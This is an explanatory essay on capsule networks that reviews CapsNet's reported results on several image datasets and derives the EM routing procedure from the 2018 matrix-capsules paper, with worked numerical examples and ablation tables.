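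The network is the same as the one used for MNIST, but trained with a slower learning-rate schedule. The larger canvas gives it 3,200 primary capsules instead of 1,152, and 11.36 million weights. It predicts the two digits whose class capsules are longest. There are 45 possible pairs of different digits, so a random guess would get both right about 2% of the time.

The error was 8.1% for a convolutional baseline, 7.5% for CapsNet with one pass, and 5.2% (rounded to 5.0% in the paper's text) for CapsNet with three passes. The two versions of CapsNet have the same layers, losses and decoder, so the 2.3-point difference comes from the two extra passes. Those passes removed almost a third of the one-pass version's mistakes and account for about four-fifths of the three-pass version's lead over the baseline.

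This is the strongest evidence for routing in the paper. The gap is 230,000 of the ten million test images. The test images are all made from the same 10,000 digits, but a gap this large is unlikely to depend on a few unusual digits. The paper gives no standard deviations for MultiMNIST. However, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, later found a similar gap, 6.7% against 9.9%, with a tenth as many training images.

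The benefit also appeared with overlapping digits, as the theory predicts. When an 8 overlaps a 1, a plain sum of the votes gives the 1's strokes as much weight in the 8 capsule as the 8's own strokes, and routing can reduce that weight. A plain sum does little harm when an image contains one digit, because nearly every stroke belongs to the same whole.

It is less clear whether routing sorts strokes into digits in practice. Sabour and colleagues note that more routing passes generally increase the network's capacity, so the extra passes could help without doing any such sorting. One NIPS reviewer asked to see an example of routing suppressing a vote that disagrees with the others. The published paper shows the decoder's drawings, but not the coupling coefficients for any image.

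The decoder's drawings are still informative. During training, the decoder receives one digit's vector at a time and learns to reproduce that digit's original image, which the researchers have because they used it to build the pair. At test time, they decode the two longest capsule vectors separately and assign the nonzero pixels in each drawing to that digit, so a pixel can belong to both. In the published samples, the drawings separate the digits and keep their positions and styles. The paper reports no score for this separation, so the only evidence is selected pictures, including two failures. In one failure, the network misread the 8 in a pair of 2 and 8 as a 7.

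This training procedure complicates the comparison with the convolutional baseline. The researchers had tuned the baseline by widening a small network until accuracy peaked, at 24.56 million weights, but it learned only from the labels, while CapsNet also learned from clean images of the separate digits. Both the one-pass and three-pass versions of CapsNet had this extra information, so it doesn't affect the evidence for routing.

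Sabour and colleagues also compared their result with one from *Multiple Object Recognition with Visual Attention* (Ba, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu, 2014), which used a network that looks at one small region after another. That network had 5% error on digit pairs with less than 4% overlap, which Sabour and colleagues call a much easier task. The lower overlap did make it easier, but the digits were somewhere in a 100 × 100 image with distracting noise, the network had four glimpses to find them, and the two digits could be of the same class, which CapsNet cannot represent. Because the tasks differed in these ways, the matching error rates are weak evidence about which method is better.

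### Transformed digits

If the argument for pose is right, a capsule network should cope with viewpoints it has not seen. To check this, Sabour and colleagues trained CapsNet and a convolutional network on MNIST digits placed at random positions on a 40 × 40 background, then tested both on affNIST. The only rotation, scaling or shearing in the training set came from natural variation in handwriting.

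According to the University of Toronto's *affNIST* page, the digits are rotated by up to 20 degrees either way, and their height and width each change by up to 20%. Shearing tilts a horizontal line by up to about 11 degrees. Digits can be shifted by any amount that keeps all their ink in the frame. These shifts make the dataset a test of position as well, because a typical digit can move about ten pixels from the center, while the training digits could move only six.

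A network that is better at recognizing digits in general would probably also do better on transformed digits, even if it handled the transformations no better. To rule this out, the researchers stopped training early, at a point where the two networks were equally accurate on digits that they had only shifted:

| Network | Shifted digits | affNIST |
|---|---|---|
| CapsNet | 99.23% | 79% |
| Convolutional network | 99.22% | 66% |

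The matching makes the 13-point gap more convincing, but Sabour and colleagues describe this CapsNet as under-trained and do not say how either network would have done after full training. They also do not give the number of runs. They say the convolutional network used max-pooling and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and had a similar number of parameters, but they do not list its layers. Gu and colleagues, however, list it as the network from the MNIST experiment, with 35.4 million weights, compared with 13.5 million for CapsNet at this image size.

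The experiment does not separate the effect of routing from that of the rest of CapsNet, because the paper reports no one-pass run on affNIST. One NIPS reviewer, who listed the robustness result among the paper's strengths, still wrote that it "was attributed to the dynamic routing". When other researchers later ran CapsNet without routing, its affNIST accuracy was slightly higher, at 81.8% in the comparison by Gu and colleagues.

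CapsNet's score is also low for a network with the geometry of viewpoint changes built in. The paper says that transformation matrices contain knowledge that "automatically generalizes to novel viewpoints", yet CapsNet misclassified a fifth of the digits after fairly mild affine transformations. The paper's experimental section makes a weaker claim, that the network is "moderately robust to small affine transformations".

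### Changing one number in a capsule

Sabour and colleagues used the decoder to find out what the 16 numbers in a class capsule mean. They computed the capsule's vector for a digit, changed one number by amounts from −0.25 to +0.25 in steps of 0.05, and decoded each altered vector. The largest changes are substantial, since a vector of length 0.9 spread evenly over 16 numbers would have entries of size about 0.23.

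The digits changed smoothly and recognizably. One number almost always controlled the digit's width, while others changed stroke thickness or the slant of one part. For the digit 6, different numbers controlled the length of the upper stroke and the size of the loop. Nobody specified these properties in training, so this is good evidence that a class capsule holds a usable description of how someone wrote the digit.

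The experiment is weaker evidence that the numbers are a pose in the geometric sense. Some of them mix several properties, such as width and position, or size and thickness. The experiment also changes the vector and observes the image, whereas a test of equivariance would do the reverse. The paper does not compare the results with those of a one-pass CapsNet or an ordinary network trained with a decoder. Gu and colleagues later traced the effect to the reconstruction loss and the squashing function.

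### Toys, house numbers and photographs

On smallNORB, the researchers shrank the images of toys to 48 × 48 pixels, trained on random 32 × 32 crops and tested on the central crop. The architecture they had used for MNIST reached 2.7% error, which they call on par with the state of the art. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) holds the record they cite, 2.53% error with a convolutional network. The 2.7% is a good result for a network designed for digits. However, the test images show new toys from the same directions as the training images, so the result doesn't measure how well the network handles new viewpoints.

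A smaller CapsNet trained on 73,257 images had a 4.3% error rate on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. Chang and Chen had reached 1.81%, but with about eight times as many training images.

CIFAR-10 was the hardest test and gave the weakest result. Sabour and colleagues doubled the number of primary capsule types to 64, trained on 24 × 24 patches and combined seven networks to get 10.6% error. They describe this as about what convolutional networks achieved when first applied to CIFAR-10, and cite Zeiler and Fergus (2013), *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. But the lowest single-network error in that paper is 15.13%. The comparison probably dates from the submitted version of the capsule paper, for which a NIPS reviewer quotes an error of 15.7%. The published result was therefore better than the comparison suggests, but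 still behind the 6.75% that Chang and Chen had reached in 2015 with one network. Convolutional networks can now reach this level of accuracy after a few seconds of training, as *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) shows.

The researchers blame the tendency of capsules to account for everything in an image, since the backgrounds in CIFAR-10 are too varied for a network of reasonable size to model. The "none-of-the-above" option in the softmax gave child capsules somewhere else to send votes from grass or sky, but this only partly solved the problem. The reconstruction loss, which rewards the network for reproducing the background, does not seem to be responsible, because the instructions for the released code, in a copy on the developer site Juejin, switch it off for CIFAR-10. The paper reports no test of the researchers' explanation, such as removing the backgrounds or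 varying the clutter.

The 2017 paper also does not give one-pass test errors for smallNORB or CIFAR-10. *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm* (Paik, Kwak and Kim, 2019) later compared dynamic routing with uniform routing on both datasets, using a different feature extractor, and found that dynamic routing did no better on either. One NIPS reviewer of the 2017 paper had asked for a test of whether the robustness to affine transformations carried over to CIFAR-10, and wrote that a positive result would change their vote.

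### How mature the method was

Sabour and colleagues based their hopes for capsules more on an argument about efficiency than on these scores. Convolution handles shifts, but a convolutional network needs either many copies of each feature detector or many more training images to handle the other affine transformations. Both numbers grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten settings for each of the four dimensions other than shifts, every detector would need 10,000 copies, while a capsule could describe the same variation with a few numbers. None of the experiments measured this saving.

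The researchers compared capsules to recurrent neural networks for speech recognition. Hidden Markov models, an older statistical method, had dominated that field for thirty years despite storing information much less efficiently than recurrent networks. The researchers thought capsules in 2017 were at about the stage that recurrent networks for speech had reached at the start of the century. They wrote that there were fundamental reasons to believe capsules were better, but that the approach "probably requires a lot more small insights" before it can outperform a highly developed technology. They called the result on overlapping digits an early sign that the direction was worth exploring.

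## 2018: EM routing

Hinton and colleagues replaced most of dynamic routing in their 2018 paper on matrix capsules. They listed three faults in their 2017 procedure and designed a new one, EM routing, to avoid them.

"Matrix Capsules with EM Routing" objects to the 2017 network's use of a vector's length as the probability that an entity is present. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the network has to squash each vector to a length below 1, a step the paper calls "unprincipled". The paper argues that squashing prevents the routing passes from minimizing any sensible quantity. Without such a quantity, it is hard to say whether another pass improves the answer.

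They also criticized using a cosine to measure agreement, although the 2017 procedure actually uses the scalar product, which also depends on the vectors' lengths. A cosine levels off near its maximum. Narrowing the angle from 10 degrees to 1 degree raises it only from 0.985 to 0.9998, even though a match within 1 degree is much less likely to be an accident. EM routing instead uses the negative logarithm of the votes' variance. Dividing the votes' standard deviation by ten adds 4.6 to this measure, however small the deviation already is.

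The remaining fault is that the transformation matrices have too many weights. Transforming one vector of 16 numbers into another takes a 16 × 16 matrix, which has 256 weights. If the 16 numbers are arranged as a 4 × 4 matrix instead, the transformation matrix can also be 4 × 4, with only 16 weights.

### Poses as matrices

Each capsule in the new design has a 4 × 4 pose matrix $M$ and, separately, an activation $a$ between 0 and 1. Child $i$ votes for the pose of parent $j$ by multiplying its own pose by a learned transformation matrix:

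$$V_{ij} = M_i W_{ij}$$

This is the same product as in the mouth and nose example, extended to three dimensions. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues consider 4 × 4 matrices sufficient in theory, provided the network extracts sensible entities from the image.

As in that example, if the children's poses change correctly with the viewpoint, their votes do too, whatever weights the network has learned. A general 16 × 16 matrix applied to a vector would not guarantee this. However, multiplying on the right is less flexible, because it combines numbers only within a row of $M_i$.

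As in CapsNet, however, nothing forces the learned matrix to encode a real pose. Hinton and colleagues say only that it "could learn to represent" the relationship between the entity and the viewer.

Separating activation from pose also changes the effect of an uncertain child capsule. A half-active child produces the same vote as a fully active one, but the vote has half the weight. In dynamic routing, the vote itself would be shorter, so uncertainty about whether a part is present would alter its prediction of the whole.

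### Fitting a mixture of Gaussians

EM routing takes its loop from expectation-maximization (EM), a standard method in statistics. Suppose a set of data points came from several Gaussian distributions (bell curves), but nobody recorded which point came from which. The sources and the Gaussians' means and variances are both unknown, but either would be easy to work out given the other. EM therefore starts with a guess and alternates between estimating the sources and calculating each Gaussian's mean and variance.

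The expectation step, or E-step, calculates the probability $r_{ij}$ that point $x_i$ came from Gaussian $j$:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\pi_j\,N(x_i;\mu_j,\sigma_j^2)}{\sum_k \pi_k\,N(x_i;\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)}$$

Here $N$ is the height of the bell curve at $x_i$, called the probability density, and $\pi_j$ is the mixing proportion, the share of all the data that belongs to Gaussian $j$. The maximization step, or M-step, refits each Gaussian to the $n$ points, weighted by these probabilities:

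$$\mu_j = \frac{\sum_i r_{ij}x_i}{\sum_i r_{ij}},\qquad \sigma_j^2 = \frac{\sum_i r_{ij}(x_i-\mu_j)^2}{\sum_i r_{ij}},\qquad \pi_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_{ij}$$

Unlike dynamic routing, EM has an objective function. Neal and Hinton (1998) showed in *A View of the EM Algorithm* that both steps improve this function, which resembles the free energy of physics with its sign reversed. The energy of assigning a point to a Gaussian is the negative logarithm of the point's density under that Gaussian, so a good fit has low energy. Free energy is the average energy minus the entropy of the assignments. The entropy is highest when every point is spread evenly over all the Gaussians.

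The M-step reduces the energy by moving and resizing the Gaussians. The E-step chooses the assignment probabilities that best balance assigning each point to the Gaussian that fits it best against spreading it evenly across the Gaussians. Each probability is then proportional to $e^{-\text{energy}}$, as in a softmax. Neither step can increase the free energy, so another pass of ordinary EM never makes the fit worse by this measure.

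In EM routing, the parents are the Gaussians and the children's votes are the data points. The parent's mean $\mu_j$, rearranged as a 4 × 4 matrix, is its pose, and $r_{ij}$ is the coupling coefficient. A parent's pose is therefore an average of votes, whereas dynamic routing uses a sum. 苏 (2018), in *Three Flavors of Capsule*, points out that an average doesn't grow as more votes arrive, so its length cannot show how much support a parent has. Each parent therefore needs a separate activation.

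### Two changes to the mixture

In an ordinary mixture, every Gaussian fits the same data. If all the Gaussians start with equal shares of every point, they get identical means and variances and never separate, so they need different starting positions. In a capsule layer, as in dynamic routing, each parent has its own transformation matrices and therefore fits its own version of the data. The parents therefore differ from the first pass onward, even with equal couplings, and Hinton and colleagues say this generally leads to much faster convergence.

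EM routing changes only the means, variances, activations and couplings. It must not adjust the transformation matrices, because it would then shrink them all to zero, making the votes identical and their agreement perfect but meaningless. Backpropagation learns the matrices from the classification loss through the unrolled routing passes, as in CapsNet.

The other change replaces each Gaussian's mixing proportion with an activation, the probability that the parent is switched on for the current image. This is needed because a layer contains parents for many kinds of object, most of which are absent from any given image. Activations do not have to add up to 1 as mixing proportions do, so it is possible for several parents to be fully active at once, or for none to be.

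A mixing proportion measures only how many votes a parent attracts, but 苏 argues that an activation should also reflect how closely those votes agree. When Hinton and colleagues used mixing proportions as activations, their error on smallNORB rose from 1.8% to 4.5%.

### When to switch a parent on

The activation formula comes from the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one that gives the shortest combined description of the data and the model itself. In an efficient code, an outcome of probability $p$ takes $-\ln p$ units to describe, so more likely outcomes have shorter descriptions. For continuous quantities such as poses, the calculation uses probability density instead of probability.

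Let $n_j = \sum_i r_{ij}$ be the total weight of the children assigned to parent $j$. If the parent is off, describing their poses costs a fixed amount, $-\beta_u$, per child. If the parent is on, describing the parent costs $-\beta_a$, and describing the children costs more the further their votes lie from its mean. For one of the 16 pose numbers, $h$, this second cost is

$$\text{cost}_j^h = -\sum_i r_{ij}\ln P^h_{i|j} = \left(\ln\sigma_j^h + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\ln 2\pi\right) n_j$$

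where $P^h_{i|j}$ is the density of that number in child $i$'s vote under parent $j$'s Gaussian. The individual distances disappear from the result because $\sigma_j^2$ is their weighted average square. All that remains is the number of children and the spread of their votes.

This formula is correct with the paper's weights. 苏 says that the constant ½ should not be multiplied by the number of children, but 苏 rescales the weights to add up to 1 for each parent, and with those weights the multiplication makes no difference. 苏 also interprets the average cost per child as the entropy of the cluster, which is low when the votes are concentrated.

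The saving from switching the parent on is the cost when it is off minus the cost when it is on. The logistic function, $\text{logistic}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, turns the saving into a probability:

$$a_j = \text{logistic}\left(\lambda\Big(\beta_a - \beta_u n_j - \sum_h \text{cost}_j^h\Big)\right)$$

If both options cost the same, the activation is 0.5. The inverse temperature $\lambda$ controls how sharply the activation responds to a saving. When $\lambda$ is low, all activations stay near 0.5, and as it rises they move towards 0 or 1. Hinton and colleagues raise $\lambda$ on a fixed schedule so that activations stay closer to 0.5 in the early passes, but they do not give the values of $\lambda$. 苏 considers the schedule unnecessary.

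The network learns both biases, $\beta_a$ and $\beta_u$, along with the transformation matrices. The paper is inconsistent about how many biases there are. It mentions "two learned biases per capsule" but says elsewhere that $\beta_a$ is the same for all capsules.

A parent capsule compares its inputs with one another, rather than with a stored pattern of weights as an ordinary unit does. It can therefore become active for a pose that never occurred in training, provided the votes for that pose agree.

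### One pass, step by step

The procedure starts by dividing every child's coupling equally among the parents. Each pass then begins with the M-step, which multiplies the couplings by the children's activations and refits the Gaussians:

$$R_{ij} \leftarrow R_{ij}\,a_i$$

$$w_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{kj}},\qquad \mu_j^h = \sum_i w_{ij}V_{ij}^h,\qquad (\sigma_j^h)^2 = \sum_i w_{ij}\big(V_{ij}^h-\mu_j^h\big)^2$$

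Here $w_{ij}$ is child $i$'s share of the total weight assigned to parent $j$.

Next, it computes the costs and activations:

$$\text{cost}^h = (\beta_u + \ln\sigma_j^h)\sum_i R_{ij},\qquad a_j = \text{logistic}\Big(\lambda\big(\beta_a - \sum_h \text{cost}^h\big)\Big)$$

These formulas are shorter than those in the derivation because $\beta_u$ has absorbed the constants ½ and ½ ln 2π. It also now applies once per pose number rather than once per child. Its value therefore differs from its value in the derivation, but training can learn either version. Because the short form multiplies $\sum_i R_{ij}$ by $\beta_u + \ln\sigma_j^h$, each additional child raises the parent's activation if the spread $\sigma_j^h$ is below $e^{-\beta_u}$ and lowers it if the spread is above that.

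The E-step then computes the density of each whole vote and updates the couplings:

$$p_{ij} = \prod_h \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma_j^h}\exp\left(-\frac{(V_{ij}^h-\mu_j^h)^2}{2(\sigma_j^h)^2}\right),\qquad R_{ij} = \frac{a_j\,p_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k\,p_{ik}}$$

The formula is the same as in an ordinary mixture, with the activation in place of the mixing proportion. Each child's couplings add up to 1 over the parents, as in dynamic routing. In a related derivation, *CapsID* (2026), a paper on a recommender system, interprets the system's capsule routing as a single E-step on Gaussians of equal variance.

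Hinton and colleagues normally run three passes for each pair of layers. As in dynamic routing, the last update of the couplings does not affect the output, so a single pass uses equal couplings. However, a single pass of EM routing still measures how tightly the votes cluster and sets the activations accordingly, unlike a single pass of dynamic routing.

### Four children and two parents

Suppose poses are single numbers and four fully active children vote for two parents, A and B. Let $\beta_u = 0$, $\beta_a = 1.5$ and $\lambda = 1$ in every pass. These values keep the activations in the middle of their range, but a trained network could have quite different parameter values.

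| | Vote for A | Vote for B |
|---|---|---|
| Child 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Child 2 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Child 3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Child 4 | 6.0 | 2.1 |

Children 1 and 2 nearly agree about A, and children 3 and 4 nearly agree about B. In the first pass every coupling is 0.5, so A's mean is the plain average of its votes:

$$\mu_A = \frac{1.0+1.2+4.0+6.0}{4} = 3.05,\qquad \sigma_A^2 = \frac{2.05^2+1.85^2+0.95^2+2.95^2}{4} \approx 4.31$$

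The spread $\sigma_A$ is 2.08, and its logarithm is 0.730. The total weight is 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the cost is 2 × 0.730 = 1.46. The activation is logistic(1.5 − 1.46) ≈ 0.510. The same steps give B a mean of 2.275, a spread of 1.78, a cost of 1.16 and an activation of 0.585.

In the E-step, child 1's vote for A lies 2.05 from A's mean and has a density of 0.118. Its vote for B lies 2.275 from B's mean and has a density of 0.099. Its new coupling to A is

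$$\frac{0.510\times0.118}{0.510\times0.118+0.585\times0.099} \approx 0.509$$

The vote fits A slightly better, but B's higher activation nearly cancels the advantage. The other children's couplings to A become 0.618, 0.405 and 0.215.

The second pass repeats the calculation with these weights. A's mean falls to

$$\mu_A = \frac{0.509(1.0)+0.618(1.2)+0.405(4.0)+0.215(6.0)}{1.748} \approx 2.38$$

and its spread falls to 1.81, because the two distant votes now count for less. A's activation rises to 0.614 and B's to 0.627. A third pass continues in the same direction:

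| | Start | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling of child 1 to A | 0.500 | 0.509 | 0.613 | 0.684 |
| Coupling of child 2 to A | 0.500 | 0.618 | 0.796 | 0.926 |
| Coupling of child 3 to A | 0.500 | 0.405 | 0.360 | 0.232 |
| Coupling of child 4 to A | 0.500 | 0.215 | 0.102 | 0.019 |
| Mean of A | – | 3.05 | 2.38 | 1.93 |
| Spread of A | – | 2.08 | 1.81 | 1.49 |
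| Activation of A | – | 0.510 | 0.614 | 0.679 |
| Mean of B | – | 2.28 | 2.11 | 1.97 |
| Spread of B | – | 1.78 | 1.55 | 1.26 |
| Activation of B | – | 0.585 | 0.627 | 0.732 |

The couplings sort the children correctly, but slowly. After three passes, A's pose is still 1.93, well above the 1.1 that children 1 and 2 nearly agree on, because child 3's vote still raises it. The activations are moderate partly because $\lambda$ stayed at 1. With $\lambda = 3$ in the third pass alone, they would be 0.90 and 0.95.

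Real poses have 16 numbers, which pushes the couplings much closer to 0 or 1. After the first pass, child 4's vote is 3.2 times as dense under B as under A. If all 16 numbers showed this pattern, their densities would multiply to give a ratio of about 110 million to one. The model treats the 16 numbers as independent, so related errors count as separate evidence. The couplings can also become too extreme because a Gaussian that ends up with a single vote has zero variance and unlimited density.

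Steep densities do help when an image contains clutter. A child still cannot discard its vote, but the vote can go to a parent that is almost switched off. Suppose that a stray vote lies five spreads from the mean of a fully active parent, where the density is about 4 millionths of its peak. If the vote falls near the mean of an inactive parent with an activation of 0.01 and a spread ten times as wide, that parent receives more than 99% of it. The stray vote then has almost no influence on the active parent's pose.

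### An incorrect but cheap cost

Hinton and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the description-length argument. The formula is supposed to measure the description length of the children's poses, but it measures that of their votes, which are the poses after transformation. A transformation matrix can stretch or shrink distances, which changes how tight a cluster appears.

In the worked example, suppose the transformations for A made all the votes for A ten times smaller: 0.10, 0.12, 0.40 and 0.60. Relative to the size of their votes, the children would agree about A as well as before, but A's spread would be ten times smaller and its densities ten times higher. Its activation after the first pass would rise from 0.510 to 0.990, and the four couplings to A would become 0.95, 0.97, 0.93 and 0.84. Children 3 and 4 would be assigned mostly to A, the wrong parent, only because the scale of the votes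 changed.

The determinant of a transformation measures how much it expands or contracts volumes. Multiplying each vote's density by the determinant's absolute value gives the density of the original pose. In the example, the determinant is 1/10, which cancels the tenfold increase. If two parents' clusters of votes are equally tight, the one whose transformations have larger determinants is therefore the better model of the children.

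Hinton and colleagues describe a correct alternative, in which the network maps each parent's mean back through the inverse of the transformation matrix to predict each child's pose, then compares that prediction with the child's actual pose in the child's own units. They rejected this because it requires inverting the transformation matrices and multiplying by the inverses again whenever a mean changes, which happens in every pass. The method they chose computes all the votes once and reuses them, so extra passes add little computation.

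*An Algorithm for Routing Capsules in All Domains* (2019) also calls the inversions impractical. It replaces the two description costs with a net benefit for the data a parent capsule uses and a net cost for the data it ignores.

Hinton and colleagues defend the incorrect cost by noting that the transformation matrices learn from the classification loss. If the matrices were trained to maximize the density of the votes, they could increase it just by shrinking. The classification loss rewards shrinking only if it improves the answers. This is a good defense of the training method, but it does not make the couplings correct probabilities. The scale of a parent's transformations acts as an additional learned preference for or against that parent, so a coupling reflects this preference as well as agreement.

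### The shared free energy

The incorrect cost need not prevent the passes from converging. Hinton and colleagues point out that the steps can still reduce one free energy as long as they all use the same energies, even the wrong ones. They state that the M-step, the E-step and the activation update do this, each adjusting different quantities. The function they give is

$$F=\sum_j\Big[-\beta_a a_j + a_j\ln a_j+(1-a_j)\ln(1-a_j)+\sum_h\text{cost}_j^h+\beta_u\sum_i r_{ij}+\sum_i a_i r_{ij}\ln r_{ij}\Big]$$

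The first term is the cost of describing the active parents. The next two together are the negative entropy of the switches, which is lowest when an activation is 0.5. The terms with $\text{cost}_j^h$ and $\beta_u$ cover the children's poses, and the last term is the negative entropy of the couplings, weighted by the children's activations $a_i$.

This function would address the first criticism of dynamic routing, but the printed version does not match the procedure. It does not multiply the costs of the children's poses by $a_j$, so the activation that minimizes $F$, with everything else fixed, is logistic($\beta_a$), regardless of the votes. In the worked example, that would be 0.82 for both parents in every pass. Multiplying those costs by $a_j$ gives the activation formula at $\lambda = 1$.

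The E-step also makes the couplings proportional to $a_j p_{ij}$, whereas minimizing the printed function would make them proportional to $p_{ij}$. In addition, the inverse temperature changes between passes, which changes the activation rule. So EM routing comes closer than dynamic routing to having a proper objective, but the guarantee that Neal and Hinton established for ordinary EM does not apply to it.

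### Convolutional capsule layers

Unlike CapsNet, the 2018 network routes between three pairs of layers and shares its transformation matrices across positions, so what it learns about a part in one corner of the image applies everywhere. The sizes below are for the 32 × 32 training crops of smallNORB images, without edge padding.

| Layer | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 5 × 5 kernels moving two steps at a time | 14 × 14 map with 32 channels | 1,632 |
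| Primary capsules | 14 × 14 grid of 32 types | 17,952 |
| First convolutional capsule layer, 3 × 3 kernels moving two steps at a time | 6 × 6 grid of 32 types | 147,456 |
| Second convolutional capsule layer, 3 × 3 kernels moving one step at a time | 4 × 4 grid of 32 types | 147,456 |
| Class capsules | 5 capsules | 2,560 |

The layer sizes give a total of about 317,000 of these weights, excluding the routing biases, which is close to the paper's figure of 310,000. Each primary capsule's pose is a linear transformation of the 32 channels at its position, and its activation is the logistic function of a weighted sum of the same channels.

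The table also shows that matrix poses need fewer weights than vector poses. A parent in a convolutional capsule layer receives votes from a 3 × 3 block of positions with 32 capsule types each, or 288 children. With 32 parent types, the layer needs 9,216 transformation matrices. Each has 16 weights, for a total of 147,456. Vector poses with 16 elements would need 256 weights per matrix, or about 2.36 million in total.

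Sharing weights does not reduce the number of votes. The 1,152 parents in the first convolutional capsule layer receive 331,776 votes in total, about 29 times as many as in CapsNet, and each pass of EM has to process all of them.

Routing in these layers is local, so a parent sends feedback only to the children in its 3 × 3 block. Because the blocks overlap, a child's assignment is divided among parents of the same type at several positions as well as parents of different types. Between the two convolutional capsule layers, a child near the middle of the grid has 288 possible parents, while a child in a corner has only 32.

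### Coordinate addition

The class capsules cover the whole image, so the network shares one transformation matrix per class among all 16 positions of a given capsule type. Identical poses at different positions would therefore produce identical votes, and the locations of the parts would be lost. Hinton and colleagues preserve them with what they call coordinate addition. They scale the row and column of the center of each child's receptive field (the region of the image it covers) and add them to the first two numbers in the right-hand column of the vote matrix. In computer graphics, that column holds an object's position.

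Suppose a wheel capsule centered at row 0.7, column 0.3 predicts that the middle of a car is 0.2 higher and 0.2 to the right. Rows are counted downwards, so the two numbers in its vote are −0.2 and 0.2. A window capsule centered at row 0.4, column 0.6 predicts that the middle is 0.1 lower and 0.1 to the left, which gives 0.1 and −0.1. These votes disagree, but adding each capsule's own coordinates to its vote puts the middle of the car at (0.5, 0.5) in both cases.

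The addition encourages learned transformations in which those two numbers represent an entity's fine position relative to the center of the child's receptive field. It gives only two of the 16 numbers a geometric meaning.

### Spread loss

The 2018 network learns from a new loss, which compares the activation of the correct class, $a_t$, with that of each wrong class, $a_i$:

$$L = \sum_{i\neq t}\max\big(0,\,m-(a_t-a_i)\big)^2$$

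In spread loss, a wrong class adds to the loss only if its activation comes within the margin $m$ of the correct class's activation. The loss depends only on the gap between classes, whereas CapsNet's margin loss compares each class with a fixed target.

The margin rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.9 during training. If the correct class has an activation of 0.6 and a wrong class has 0.3, the gap of 0.3 adds nothing to the loss at the start but adds 0.36 at the end. Hinton and colleagues say that starting with a small margin prevents dead capsules in the earlier layers, and that the loss makes training less sensitive to the initial weights and other settings.

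The paper describes no reconstruction decoder, so only the classification loss shapes what the poses contain. Spread loss assumes that each image has exactly one correct class. That suits smallNORB, where each image shows one toy, but the overlapping digits of MultiMNIST would require a different loss.

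## 2018 to 2023: EM routing's results, their reproduction and resistance to attack

Hinton and colleagues developed their network on smallNORB, whose toys differ in shape but not in color or background. They cropped the images as Sabour and colleagues had, and randomly varied the brightness and contrast of the training crops. The capsule network misclassified 1.8% of the 24,300 test pairs. Their own convolutional network misclassified 5.2%, and they report the previous record, set by Cireşan and colleagues, as 2.56%.

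"Matrix Capsules with EM Routing" claims 45% fewer errors than the previous record, based on a 1.4% error rate obtained by averaging activations over several crops of each test image. With a single crop, the reduction is 30%. Cireşan and colleagues, who set the previous record, also improved their result by adding distorted training images and filtered copies of each input.

The capsule network has 310,000 weights, while the convolutional network has 4.2 million. A smaller capsule network with 68,000 weights still reached 2.2% error. However, nearly all of the convolutional network's weights lie between its last feature map and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. Its two convolutional layers together have little more than 50,000 weights.

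### One pass against three

Hinton and colleagues also trained the network with different numbers of routing passes:

| Passes | Test error | Misclassified pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7% | 2,357 |
| 2 | 2.2% | 535 |
| 3 | 1.8% | 437 |
| 5 | 3.9% | 948 |

Two extra passes remove four-fifths of the one-pass network's mistakes, and the first accounts for almost all of that reduction. This is the best published evidence for routing. The layers, the loss and the number of weights are the same in every row, and the 7.9-point gap is much larger than the 2.3 points that dynamic routing gained on overlapping digits. The one-pass network already bases its activations on how tightly the votes cluster, and lacks only the updates to the couplings.

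Still, the networks may differ in more than the number of passes. The inverse temperature λ rises with each pass, so if Hinton and colleagues kept to their schedule, the one-pass network computed its final activations at the lowest value of λ. A low λ keeps activations near 0.5, although the spread loss eventually penalizes any gap below 0.9 between the activation of the correct class and that of another class. Training can compensate by enlarging the learned biases or rescaling the votes, but nobody knows how fully it did. Hinton and colleagues also don't mention tuning the one-pass network separately.

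The one-pass network is also a weak baseline, making almost twice as many mistakes as the ordinary convolutional network. With equal couplings, a parent has to fit its Gaussian to every vote it receives, and the irrelevant votes widen the spread on which its activation depends. An architecture built around tight clusters should do worse when it has no way to find them. The 9.7% error rate therefore shows that this network needs its routing updates, but not whether a network designed for equal couplings would need them. Paik and colleagues found that dynamic routing had no advantage over equal couplings on the same toy images.

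The test set also shows only 25 toys, each in 972 of its 24,300 image pairs, so a network that always got one toy wrong would have 4% error from that toy alone. The gap in error between one pass and three equals about two toys' worth of image pairs, while the gap between two passes and three equals a tenth of the pairs for one toy. Hinton and colleagues give no standard deviations. The larger gap would probably remain if the experiment were repeated with other toys and starting weights, but the smaller one might not.

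They made other changes to the three-pass network, which put the effect of routing in proportion:

| Three-pass network | Test error |
|---|---|
| as designed | 1.8% |
| without coordinate addition | 2.6% |
| with vector poses | 2.9% |
| with vector poses, without coordinate addition | 3.2% |
| with CapsNet's margin loss | 3.2% |
| with cross-entropy loss | 5.8% |

Replacing spread loss with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, lowers the capsule network's accuracy by 4 points, about half as much as dropping the routing updates does. The capsule network then does slightly worse than the convolutional one. Hinton and colleagues do not report the convolutional network's results with spread loss, so part of the capsule network's lead may come from the loss.

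The 2018 paper also has plots that come close to an example a NIPS reviewer had requested in 2017, of a vote being suppressed. For three test images, they show how far the votes lie from the mean of each class capsule after each pass. In the first pass, all five class capsules have votes close to their means, because every child capsule divides its vote equally. In the second pass, most of the weight moves to the capsules with tight clusters, leaving the others with only scattered votes. For an image of a human figure, both the human and animal capsules attract clusters in this pass. The routing ends up correct for the human and for a truck. In the third image, the network confuses a plane with a car in the third pass, which Hinton and colleagues call a rare failure.

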